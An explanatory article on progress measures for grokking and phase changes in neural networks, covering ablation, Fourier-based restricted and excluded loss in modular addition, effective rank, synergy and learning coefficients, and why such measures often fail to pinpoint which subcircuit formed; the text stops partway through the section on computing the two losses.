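# Progress measures for grokking and phase changes in neural networks, and why they can fail to identify subcircuits

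## Grokking, phase changes and the definition of a progress measure

A progress measure is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's internals at successive points in training to track a developing ability before it appears in the network's outputs. Researchers became interested in these measures because of training runs in which a network made no visible progress for a long time and then, rather abruptly, could do the task.

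The best-known run of this kind is in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the first report of the phenomenon. The researchers trained a small network on division modulo 97, an arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. They used a random half of the 9,312 entries in the division table for training and kept the other half as a test. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. Before the thousandth training step, it answered almost every training question correctly. At step 100,000, it was still doing little better on the test half than guessing, which would be right about 1% of the time with 97 possible answers. Close to step one million, it answered nearly all of the test questions correctly as well.

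Power and colleagues used the name grokking for generalisation to unseen inputs that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. It surprised people because perfect training accuracy with near-chance test accuracy usually indicates memorisation, and practitioners seldom expect much from further training at that point. Power and colleagues saw the effect mainly when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On another task, near that lower limit, removing one per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. They also chose the settings of the division run to make the delay extreme.

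### What a training run records

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The division network had about 400,000 of them. At each training step, a program runs the formula on some examples, computes a loss (a single number for how wrong the answers are) and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Many runs also apply weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers examine the network as it was at step 1,000 or step 50,000.

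For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The loss is zero when the network is fully confident in the right answer, and about 4.6 when it spreads probability evenly over 97 answers. Accuracy is a coarser measure because it only counts whether the right answer has the highest probability. If the probability of the right answer rises from 2 to 40 per cent while one wrong answer stays at 45 per cent, the loss on that question falls from 3.9 to 0.9, but the accuracy does not change.

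Some sudden abilities are therefore artifacts of the metric used to measure them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this explanation for some of the reported cases but reject it for the rest, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous quantities such as the loss on single examples. The explanation also fails for grokking. In the division run, the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, so the flat accuracy curve was not hiding a steady improvement in the loss. Any progress the network made during that time would have to be detected by measuring something other than its test performance.

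A phase change is a rapid change in loss or ability during training, usually after a plateau. Grokking is one kind, but phase changes also occur where there is nothing to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave networks random strings of bits and trained them to tell whether the number of "on" bits in a small subset was odd or even. The networks had to discover which bits were in the subset. In the main experiments they saw fresh strings at every step, so they could not memorise the answers, yet their error stayed near 50 per cent for most of the run before dropping quickly. Barak, Edelman and colleagues also proved that, for an idealised network, the error is at least 49 per cent for almost all of the time before success. When they reused a limited set of strings instead, they observed grokking.

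Barak and colleagues argue that such a network approaches the solution gradually rather than finding it by random search. Random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but none of their networks did over a very large number of trials. Runs that shared the same starting weights also finished at similar times, even when the training data arrived in a different random order. Their mathematical analysis shows that the first updates to the weights already favour the relevant bits slightly, and that training amplifies this difference step by step while loss and error barely change.

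### Parts of a network, and how to remove them

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or, in the arithmetic tasks, numbers and signs. At each position it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every component reads from this list and adds its own output to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $L$ is

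$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the token itself. The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the positions in the sequence and carries information from the heavily weighted ones to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. At the end a last matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the network converts these into probabilities.

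Because everything is added to one shared sum, a head can matter in two ways. Its output may raise an answer's score directly, or a later layer may read that output and use it for something else, which researchers call composition.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation whose parts together contribute to some behaviour. Its nodes are components of the network, and its edges are flows of information between them. A subcircuit is a part of a circuit that performs one step. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and then copies what followed it, and different weights can carry out these two steps.

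Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing or replacing its output and observing how the network's answer changes. No ablation is neutral, because the rest of the network must receive some value in place of the original output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing the output with a constant tuned to minimize the loss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a resting state for a component, whose usual output may be far from zero.

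An ablation result means little unless one knows what replaced the ablated components, because that choice can decide the result. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), one experiment kept only the circuit for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3 per cent when they were resampled values. Using zeros made the circuit look better because it also removed components outside the circuit that had been pushing against the predicted token, so that token's score could end up higher than in the intact network.

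If the behaviour collapses when a part is removed, this shows only that the part was necessary under the conditions of the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) adds that another part might compensate for it on different inputs. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with everything outside it ablated. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

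### Functions as sums of waves

Any list of numbers, treated as a function of position, equals a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the discrete Fourier transform finds the height of each wave. For example, the values 3, 1, −1, 1 at positions $x = 0$ to $3$ equal $1 + 2\cos(2\pi x/4)$, a constant plus one wave that completes a single cycle over the four positions. The spike 1, 0, 0, 0 equals $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi x/4) + \tfrac14\cos(4\pi x/4)$, which has a wave at every frequency that four positions allow. The transform gives a few tall waves for a regular, repeating pattern and many small ones for an irregular table.

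Representing numbers as waves suits modular arithmetic, because a wave returns to its starting value just where the numbers wrap round. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, but the network generalised only after around 10,000 epochs. They found that the trained network used only five of the 56 available frequencies, which they called key frequencies. One can ablate a frequency, much as one ablates a head, by setting the height of its wave to zero. Their two progress measures are losses computed after such ablations. Restricted loss is computed with only the waves at the key frequencies kept in the output, and excluded loss is computed with those waves removed.

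### Competing definitions

Barak and colleagues seem to have introduced the term to this field, and their definition is the most permissive. They define a progress measure as any single number that depends on the state of training, in practice on the weights, and is "predictive of the time to successful convergence". It need not correspond to any mechanism. One of their examples is the largest distance any weight has moved from its initial value. Read literally, the definition even includes a number computed from the initial weights, if it predicts the time to convergence, although that number would stay constant throughout training.

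Nanda and colleagues give a stricter definition in their introduction, where hidden progress measures are metrics that "precede and are causally linked to" the phase transition and that vary more smoothly than it does. They require the causal link because a language model's loss often falls smoothly with size while its scores on particular tests jump. The loss would meet the smoothness requirement, but it doesn't explain why the jumps happen. Later in the paper, when they build their measures, they define them more loosely as metrics that one can compute during training and that track the model's progress.

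Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a number computed from a model's internals that varies continuously as a mechanism forms, so it can show the mechanism developing before the model's behaviour changes. They add that researchers typically derive the measure from the finished mechanism, then compute it retrospectively on the saved checkpoints.

| Definition | Must forecast the change? | Must follow a mechanism? | Must have a causal link to the change? |
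|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | Yes, its time | No | No |
| Nanda and colleagues, opening version | Must precede it | Not in the wording, though it is their method | Yes |
| Nanda and colleagues, working version | No | No | No |
| Barez and colleagues | Can show it early | Yes | Not stated |

Nanda and colleagues concede that they cannot predict when the transition will come, so their measures do not meet the condition that Barak and colleagues set. The distance a weight has moved is not tied to any particular mechanism, so it would not meet the review's definition. Later papers leave out some of these requirements. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes Barak and colleagues' measures as varying more smoothly than loss or accuracy and so giving an earlier signal, but it does not mention forecasting the time of the transition. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics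 in Grokking* (2026) requires only that internal changes related to generalisation appear before test performance improves. This criterion is easy to check and is probably what most people now mean by a progress measure, but it omits the causal link.

The causal link is also the hardest condition to satisfy. Suppose a measure starts to climb at step 2,000 and test accuracy at step 10,000. The measure may track the mechanism that later produces the right answers, or equally a side effect of some process that drives both the measure and accuracy, such as weight decay shrinking the whole network. Both explanations are consistent with the measure rising first, and saving more checkpoints can't distinguish them because it only adds detail to the same curves.

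Besides plotting curves, Nanda and colleagues ran ablations on the finished network. Ablating the key frequencies brought its performance down to chance, while ablating the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. This is good causal evidence about how the finished network computes its answers, but weaker evidence about training. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for induction heads. Ablating one in a final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not whether its formation caused the ability to develop. Testing this requires interfering with the formation itself and seeing whether the ability appears earlier, later or not at all.

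### Timing, presence and attribution

Researchers use progress measures to answer three different questions, often without separating them. The first is when something changed. A curve with a clear bend can answer this, and if the change is large enough, the ordinary loss curve will do. The second is whether the network contains a given mechanism at a particular checkpoint. To answer this, researchers have to derive the measure from a description of the mechanism and confirm with an ablation that the network is using it. The third is which part of the network produced the change.

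A progress measure can correctly show when a circuit forms, and confirm that it is the mechanism involved, without showing which part formed last. For example, a circuit might need both matching and copying, and its strength might be measured as the product of the two, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete). In one training run, matching is complete by step 1,000 and copying grows from 0 to 1 between steps 5,000 and 6,000. In a second run, the roles are reversed. The product follows the same curve in both runs, so it correctly shows that the circuit is complete by step 6,000 but doesn't distinguish late copying from late matching. Anyone who wanted to make the ability appear earlier would have to work on different weights in each run.

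Barez and colleagues point out that locating a transition in a coarse measure does not help to identify the components responsible for it. The transition may not come from a single component that forms late. In controlled experiments that they cite, many attention heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour, and their contributions added up to a sharp change in the network as a whole.

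## Measures that need no knowledge of the circuit

Nanda and colleagues could define restricted and excluded loss only after they had worked out how the trained network adds. Other researchers have looked for measures they could compute on a network nobody yet understands. These measures have to rely on general signs of learning, such as weights moving, matrices becoming simpler or neurons becoming more interdependent.

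### Sparse parities and the Fourier gap

The measure with the best theory behind it comes from the parity experiments of Barak and colleagues. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the answer is the product of the relevant bits. Suppose there are five bits and the first two are relevant. The string (+1, −1, −1, +1, +1) has the answer −1, because exactly one of its first two bits is −1. The task is hard because every wrong subset does equally badly. The product of bits 1 and 3 matches the answer on exactly half of the 32 strings, even though bit 1 is relevant, and so does the product of bits 4 and 5. The error therefore can't be used to tell which guesses are close.

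The gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) does contain a hint. Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that adds up the bits, each with a weight of 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is minus the product of this output and the right answer. Averaged over all strings, the slope for weight $i$ is

$$g_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\prod_{j\in S} x_j\Big)\, x_i\, \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_j x_j \ge 0\Big]\right],$$

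where $S$ is the set of relevant positions and the last factor is 1 when the bits sum to zero or more, and 0 otherwise. A bit multiplied by itself is 1. If $x_i$ is relevant, it therefore cancels out of the product and leaves $k-1$ bits, where $k$ is the number of relevant ones. If it is irrelevant, the product grows to $k+1$ bits. In the five-bit example the slope comes to −3/16 for each of the two relevant weights and +1/16 for each of the other three. Training moves weights against the slope, so the first step raises the relevant weights and lowers the others by a third as much.

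These averages are Fourier coefficients. For functions of bits, products of bits take the place that waves have for functions of position. A function $f$ has a Fourier gap of $\gamma$ at $S$ if

$$|\hat f(S^-)| \ge |\hat f(S^+)| + \gamma$$

for every set $S^-$ made by dropping one relevant bit and every set $S^+$ made by adding one irrelevant bit. In the example, the gap is 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8. With $n$ bits it shrinks roughly as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and a learner needs about $n^{k-1}$ examples to detect it above the noise. Ordinary training batches are much smaller than that, so the preference for the relevant bits emerges from the noise only over many steps. When Barak and colleagues plotted the individual weights, the loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

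The proof for a complete two-layer network covers only a particular choice of starting weights and very large batches. Barak and colleagues computed the gap numerically in small cases for other starting weights and other kinds of neuron, and found it comparable in size. For one kind of neuron, the gap also grew during training, which their theory does not explain.

Their weight-movement measure is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

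$$\rho(t) = \lVert w_t - w_0\rVert_\infty = \max_i\, |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|.$$

The motivation for $\rho$ is to model each weight as a random walk with a slight drift. After $t$ steps, a drift of $\beta$ per step has moved the weight by $\beta t$, while noise of size $\sigma$ per step has typically moved it by $\sigma\sqrt{t}$. If $\beta$ is 0.01 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the two are equal after 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps the drift has contributed 100 and the noise only 10. In the experiments, $\rho$ grew throughout the plateau, and its curve clearly differed from that of random walks without drift. The curve also looked different when the network trained on noise.

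Barak and colleagues point out that some progress measures are trivial. If a program checks the possible subsets one by one in a fixed order, the step number alone predicts when it will finish. They offer weight movement as evidence against random search, not as further support for the Fourier-gap explanation.

Taking the maximum also discards the most useful information, because $\rho$ doesn't show which weight has moved furthest. By the end of the plateau, the weights on the relevant bits stand out from the rest, so one can read those bits directly off the weights of a single neuron.

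### The size and rank of the weights

The weight norm is simpler still. It is the square root of the sum of all squared weights,

$$\lVert w\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2},$$

so a network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. According to Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, earlier work by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark described grokking as a slow drift from a large initial norm towards one at which the network generalises. In that account, setting the norm directly can shorten the delay or remove it.

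The norm certainly influences grokking, but it is an unreliable sign of it. Truong held the norm constant throughout training, at several different values, so it could not signal grokking. The networks still grokked, generally later when the norm was higher. When Truong let the norm change freely, its behaviour after grokking depended on the architecture. In a transformer with LayerNorm, a step that rescales the numbers at each position to a standard mean and spread, the norm tended to grow as the embedding (the table of vectors that represent the input numbers) became simpler. In the same transformer without LayerNorm, the norm and the embedding's complexity tended to rise or fall together.

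Effective rank is a way of putting a number on "simpler". A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. The ordinary rank counts how many of them are not zero, which is of little use for a trained matrix, where hardly any are exactly zero. The effective rank takes account of how evenly they share the total:

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

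For the singular values 2, 2, 2, 2, each share is 1/4 and the effective rank is 4. For 3, 1, 1, 1, the shares are 3/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, and the effective rank is about 2.3, although the ordinary rank is still 4. Roy and Vetterli, who introduced the measure, used the singular values without squaring them. That version also gives 4 for the first list but about 3.5 for the second, so figures from papers that use different versions are not comparable.

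### An audit of effective rank

Truong's paper, a single-author preprint from July 2026, tests a shortcut that is tempting with any such measure. The shortcut is to compute the effective rank of the embedding at the step where test accuracy rises and report it as the complexity of the generalising solution. This is valid only if the rank has stopped changing by then.

In Truong's experiments, compression had not finished when the networks grokked. The main experiments used small two-layer networks that learned addition and multiplication modulo 59, with six random seeds for each setting and 200,000 training steps. The effective rank at the moment of grokking was 3 to 5 times its final value. In the networks that grokked fastest, it fell from about 50 at that moment to about 7 at the end of training. Truong counted compression as finished once the rank had completed 90 per cent of this drop.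 By that definition, compression lagged generalisation by a median of 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication. The median lag varied under stricter and looser definitions but never fell below 10,000 steps.

Measuring the embedding's effective rank only at the transition could also hide whether the embedding compresses later. At the lowest fixed norm, the network only partly generalised and its embedding never compressed, with an effective rank of about 46 at grokking and 42 at the end. At the next norm up, the effective rank was similar at grokking, about 48, but fell to about 12 by the end.

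On a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm the overstatement was smaller, about 1.3 to 1.5 times, and the median lag was about 27,000 steps. These runs were erratic, and only 16 of the 21 with a fixed norm reached 90 per cent test accuracy. To find out what controls the lag, Truong computed the share of the total compression that was complete at grokking,

$$\frac{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{grok}}}{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{end}}}.$$

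The share was 0.87 for a transformer without LayerNorm and 0.25 for the same transformer with LayerNorm added. Truong calls this comparison low-powered, because it used few seeds and shorter runs, and claims only the direction of the effect. The cause of the effect is unknown. One possible explanation was that LayerNorm makes a network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, but this failed a test that Truong had specified in advance, in which a transformer with a simpler rescaling of the embedding had a share of 0.90.

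The preprint deserves some trust because Truong reports several results that went against expectations. For instance, an apparent link between the norm and the time of compression had a correlation of 0.95 in a small set of addition runs but 0.29 in a larger one. Still, all the networks are tiny, and Truong names no published study that reached a wrong conclusion by measuring the rank too early. The LayerNorm result is the most troubling for the use of effective rank as a progress measure. Most of the fall in rank came before generalisation in one transformer and after it in the other, so someone who did not already know when a network would grok could not tell from the rank alone how close it was.

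Measures of activations can behave similarly. *Less is More* (2025) estimated the local dimension of a network's representations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors near a given one spread out. The networks were trained on 10 to 50 per cent of the table for addition modulo 197. In all the runs, the average dimension on the training data typically rose for the first few thousand steps, and in the runs that grokked it then dropped significantly. Conveniently, the measurement needs no test data. But a quantity that rises and then falls has the same value at two times, so a single reading is ambiguous without the earlier part of the curve.

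### Phase transitions in the physicist's sense

Several papers from 2026 treat such whole-network quantities the way physicists treat the magnetisation of a metal. In physics, strictly speaking, only infinitely large systems have phase transitions. Finite systems always change over some range of conditions, so physicists repeat a measurement at several sizes to see whether the change would become abrupt as size goes to infinity. A steep curve from a network of one size isn't enough to show a phase transition, because a smooth crossover can look steep too.

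Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran this test on modular addition, treating the modulus $p$ as the system size and keeping the transformer the same. They measured a quantity similar to effective rank, the logarithm of the variance of the representations in the five strongest directions divided by the variance in all the others. They varied the fraction of the addition table used for training and trained 50 networks in each condition. The change became steeper as $p$ grew. At a true transition, one of their statistics should take the same value for all sizes, and it did so near a training fraction of about 0.4. The spread between random seeds also peaked near that fraction, and the peak's growth with $p$ fitted a power law much better than a curve that levels off.

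This is reasonable evidence against a smooth crossover, although the levelling-off curve was only one simple version of that alternative. Bi and colleagues leave open whether the transition is first-order, like freezing, in which two states coexist, or continuous. At the two largest values of $p$, one statistic suggested a first-order transition, but the results over seeds had a single peak where coexistence should have produced two. Their measurements come from the end of training, and the boundary they found is between amounts of training data, so it doesn't explain why an individual run improves suddenly at a particular step.

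Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, address the delay. They describe a dispute in which Rubin and colleagues proposed a first-order transition with an entropy barrier, while Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier and compared grokking to the slow settling of glass. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest instead that the network is stuck in an inferior solution until the randomness of training knocks it out. They trained a linear network with 170 weights from a checkpoint already in such a solution. It stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then improved abruptly, and the logarithm of the waiting time depended on the learning rate almost exactly as the theory of noise-driven escape predicts. From random starting weights, however, the same network converged in about 10 epochs. The experiment shows that getting stuck in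 an inferior solution can produce a long delay and a sudden jump, but the researchers had to start the network in that solution to produce them.

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Ping Wang, 2026) makes a bolder claim with weaker support. It measures how far a disturbance in the gradient spreads through a network's weights, and reports that the way this spread grows with network size changes as the network learns. The task has only four examples, used for both training and testing, so there is no generalisation to unseen inputs and hence no grokking in the usual sense. The paper relies on a companion study for evidence of grokking in that sense. These disputes don't affect the looser meaning of "phase change" in research on training.

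### Synergy between neurons

The norm and the rank describe weights or representations in bulk. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, wanted a measure of how neurons work together, and one that would also pick out a group of them. They used a quantity called the O-information. For $n$ variables it is

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{\setminus j})\big],$$

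where $H$ is entropy (the amount of uncertainty, in bits), $Z$ is the whole set and $Z_{\setminus j}$ is the set without variable $j$. Suppose that two of three variables are independent coin flips and the third records whether they differ. Any two of them determine the third, but no single one says anything about another. The whole set has an entropy of 2 bits, each variable has 1, and each pair has 2, so $\Omega = 2 + 3(1-2) = -1$. A negative value means that synergy dominates: the information lies in the combination. If all three variables are copies of one coin flip, every entropy is 1 bit and $\Omega = 1$, which indicates redundancy.

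Clauw and colleagues trained a network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. Searching every possible group of neurons would be impossible, so they clustered neurons with similar activity into 10 bins. They computed $\Omega$ for every combination of two or more bins, 1,013 in all, and took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. With low weight decay, synergy rose early, fell, and rose again before test accuracy improved. They suggest that a small early peak in synergy predicts whether a network will grok. They compared only seven training set-ups, four with different weight decay and three with different initial scales, and they say the claim needs more models and proper statistical tests.

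The search also returns the combination of bins with the highest synergy, so it might help locate the subnetwork responsible. To test this, Clauw and colleagues set all the other neurons to zero and trained the selected ones on their own. They also trained the rest without the selected ones. With higher weight decay, the selected neurons grokked in fewer epochs than the full network, but the contrast with the rest was "not that large". They attribute this to the clustering, which may have grouped the neurons badly. The test is also weak because retraining lets the remaining neurons learn the task afresh. Success therefore shows that those neurons can learn addition, but not whether they performed it in the original network.

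### The learning coefficient, for a network and for a single head

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. It describes how precisely the weights around a checkpoint have to be set to keep the loss low. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $t$ of the loss at the checkpoint. The coefficient records how fast this volume shrinks when $t$ is halved:

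$$\lambda = -\lim_{t\to 0^+} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the settings with loss at most $t$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ multiplies this length by $2^{-1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. Adding a second weight that affects the loss equally raises $\lambda$ to 1, but adding one that has no effect leaves it at 1/2. A low $\lambda$ therefore means that many weights can change with little effect on the loss, and researchers take it as a sign of a simpler solution.

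Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real network. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, use the estimate

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big).$$

The estimator starts from the checkpoint $w^*$, takes noisy training steps while pulling the weights back towards $w^*$, and averages how much the loss $\ell_n$ rises. Here $n$ is the number of examples, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss limits the weights' movement. The theory assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues therefore rely only on how the estimates rank different heads, not on their exact values. The estimator's settings also need tuning. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which applied the estimator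 to a modular-addition run with 100 checkpoints, chose them by searching a five-by-five grid.

Computing the coefficient for a whole network gives another single curve. Wang and colleagues refined this by letting only the weights of one attention head vary while all the others stay fixed, which gives a separate curve for each head. In a two-layer language model without MLPs, these curves started out similar and then diverged. When a clustering program grouped them by shape, the groups matched types of head that the researchers had identified separately from attention patterns and ablations: previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads, and "multigram" heads, which predict memorised sequences of tokens.

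A second refinement is to measure the loss on different data. At the end of training, two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that the head had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they ablated each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient, these involved more punctuation and special characters.

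The refined coefficient can therefore locate a change in a particular head, which none of the whole-network measures can do. But it measures how a head's weights affect the final loss, given everything else in the network at that checkpoint. If a later layer starts to use a head's output, the loss becomes more sensitive to that head's weights, and its coefficient may change even though the head has not changed. The coefficient also does not show which step of a computation the head performs.

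### From a number to a place

Whole-network measures lose information about where a change happened in different ways, and some of that information can be recovered. The weight norm stays the same when all the network's weights are randomly shuffled. Effective rank depends only on singular values, so rotating the embedding leaves it unchanged. When it falls from 50 to 7, the embedding has concentrated into a few directions, but in a modular-addition network the rank doesn't show which frequencies those directions represent. Computing the rank separately for each matrix narrows the search. In Truong's transformer, the overstatement at grokking was largest in the MLP's output weights, at up to 3.6 times. That comparison identifies a matrix that compressed late, but doesn't show that the matrix was involved in the network starting to generalise.

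In their work on multigram heads, Wang and colleagues used coefficients to identify which heads to examine and when, but they needed an intervention to find out what the heads were doing. Using text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only simple multigrams, they found that the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads dropped during training. This was unexpected, because ablations indicated that these heads were still mainly involved in predicting multigrams. They suspected that the heads had begun to pass information to heads in the second layer. To test this, they interfered only with what the first-layer heads sent to one second-layer head that matches brackets. The loss on nested brackets increased, starting at about the point in training where the coefficients had suggested a change of role.

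## Restricted and excluded loss in modular addition

Nanda and colleagues started from a description of the algorithm in a network that had already grokked, and based their measures on it. With an effective rank or a learning coefficient, researchers compute the number first and then need further experiments to find out what it reflects.

The paper's main network, the one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113, had four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and no LayerNorm. Its input was three tokens, the numbers $a$ and $b$ followed by an equals sign, and it gave its answer at the position of the equals sign. Each training step used the full training set of about 3,830 sums, so an epoch was a single step. Training lasted 40,000 epochs with weight decay set to 1, and all the remaining pairs were used as test data.

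### Addition as rotation

The algorithm can be pictured as turning a dial. The number $a$ turns the dial through an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. Turning it by $a$ and then by $b$ is the same as turning it by $a+b$. Adding 113 to the sum gives the dial $k$ more full turns and leaves it in the same position, so the addition is automatically modulo 113. Turning the dial back through $wc$ checks a candidate answer $c$. If $c$ is correct, the dial returns to its starting point and the cosine of its angle is 1, which is higher than for any other $c$.

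The network carries out this procedure with sines and cosines:

1. The embedding converts the inputs into $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values together and combine the products according to two trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

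3. For each candidate $c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

4. The network does all this at several frequencies and adds the results, so that the logit for $c$ is roughly $\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, where $\alpha_k$ is the weight it gives to frequency $k$.

A modulus of 7 makes the numbers manageable. Take 5 + 4, for which the right answer is 2. With $k=1$, the embedding supplies $\cos(5w) = -0.2225$, $\sin(5w) = -0.9749$, $\cos(4w) = -0.9010$ and $\sin(4w) = -0.4339$. The identities in step 2 give

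$$\cos(9w) = 0.2005 - 0.4230 = -0.2225, \qquad \sin(9w) = 0.8784 + 0.0965 = 0.9749.$$

These are also the cosine and sine of $2w$, so the network now has the same values it would have if it had started from the number 2. For candidate 3, whose cosine and sine are −0.9010 and 0.4339, step 3 gives a score of 0.2005 + 0.4230 = 0.62. Candidate 2 scores 1. The table shows all the scores for $k=1$ and $k=2$, with equal weights.

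| Candidate | Score at $k=1$ | Score at $k=2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding a second frequency raises this margin to 1.60, because both waves peak at the correct answer and mostly differ elsewhere.

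At a modulus of 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a far smaller lead. With $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The wrong answer scores −0.990 with $k=35$, so the two frequencies together rule it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies but −0.65 at $k=52$. The main network's key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5, and the answers wrong by 8 and 16 would score about 1.4 and 2.6.

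Neel Nanda explained on the podcast AXRP (2023) that multiplication is the only hard step for a network. The embedding is a lookup table with one entry per number, so it can store 113 values of a sine as easily as any other 113 values, and the last two steps are weighted sums. Part of the multiplication happens in the attention layer, because a head multiplies its attention weights by the information it carries. In two of the four heads, both factors are waves of the same frequency, so multiplying them gives the required products. The other two heads seem mainly to amplify the embedding. MLP neurons also tend to specialise in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula made of waves at a single frequency and their products explains more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity.

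### Testing the description

Regular waves in the activations would only suggest that the network uses this algorithm. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced parts of the network with what their description predicted and checked whether the network still worked. When they replaced those 433 neurons with the formulas, the loss rose by 3 per cent, from $2.41 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$, and accuracy did not change.

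They also ablated frequencies in the logits. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the key components, the loss fell by 70 per cent, to $7.24 \times 10^{-8}$. This improvement is negligible in practice, since the network already answered practically every question correctly, but it shows that the other components contributed nothing useful.

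Another test examined the path from the MLP to the logits, where almost all of the neurons' influence passes through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them alone raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

Few circuits have passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency this cleanly. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with two layers and networks on other moduli. Every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalised correctly used some version of the algorithm.

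### How to compute the two losses

Restricted and excluded loss apply the same ablations of the logits to every checkpoint. For each candidate answer, the logits form a table with 113 rows and 113 columns, one entry for each pair of inputs. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of 12,769 components, which are a constant, waves in $a$, waves in $b$, and products of a wave in $a$ with a wave in $b$. Each key frequency accounts for four of the products (cosine times cosine, sine times sine, and the two mixed ones), which makes 20 in total. The logits $z$ therefore split into three parts:

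$$z = z_{\text{constant}} + z_{\text{key}} + z_{\text{rest}}.$$

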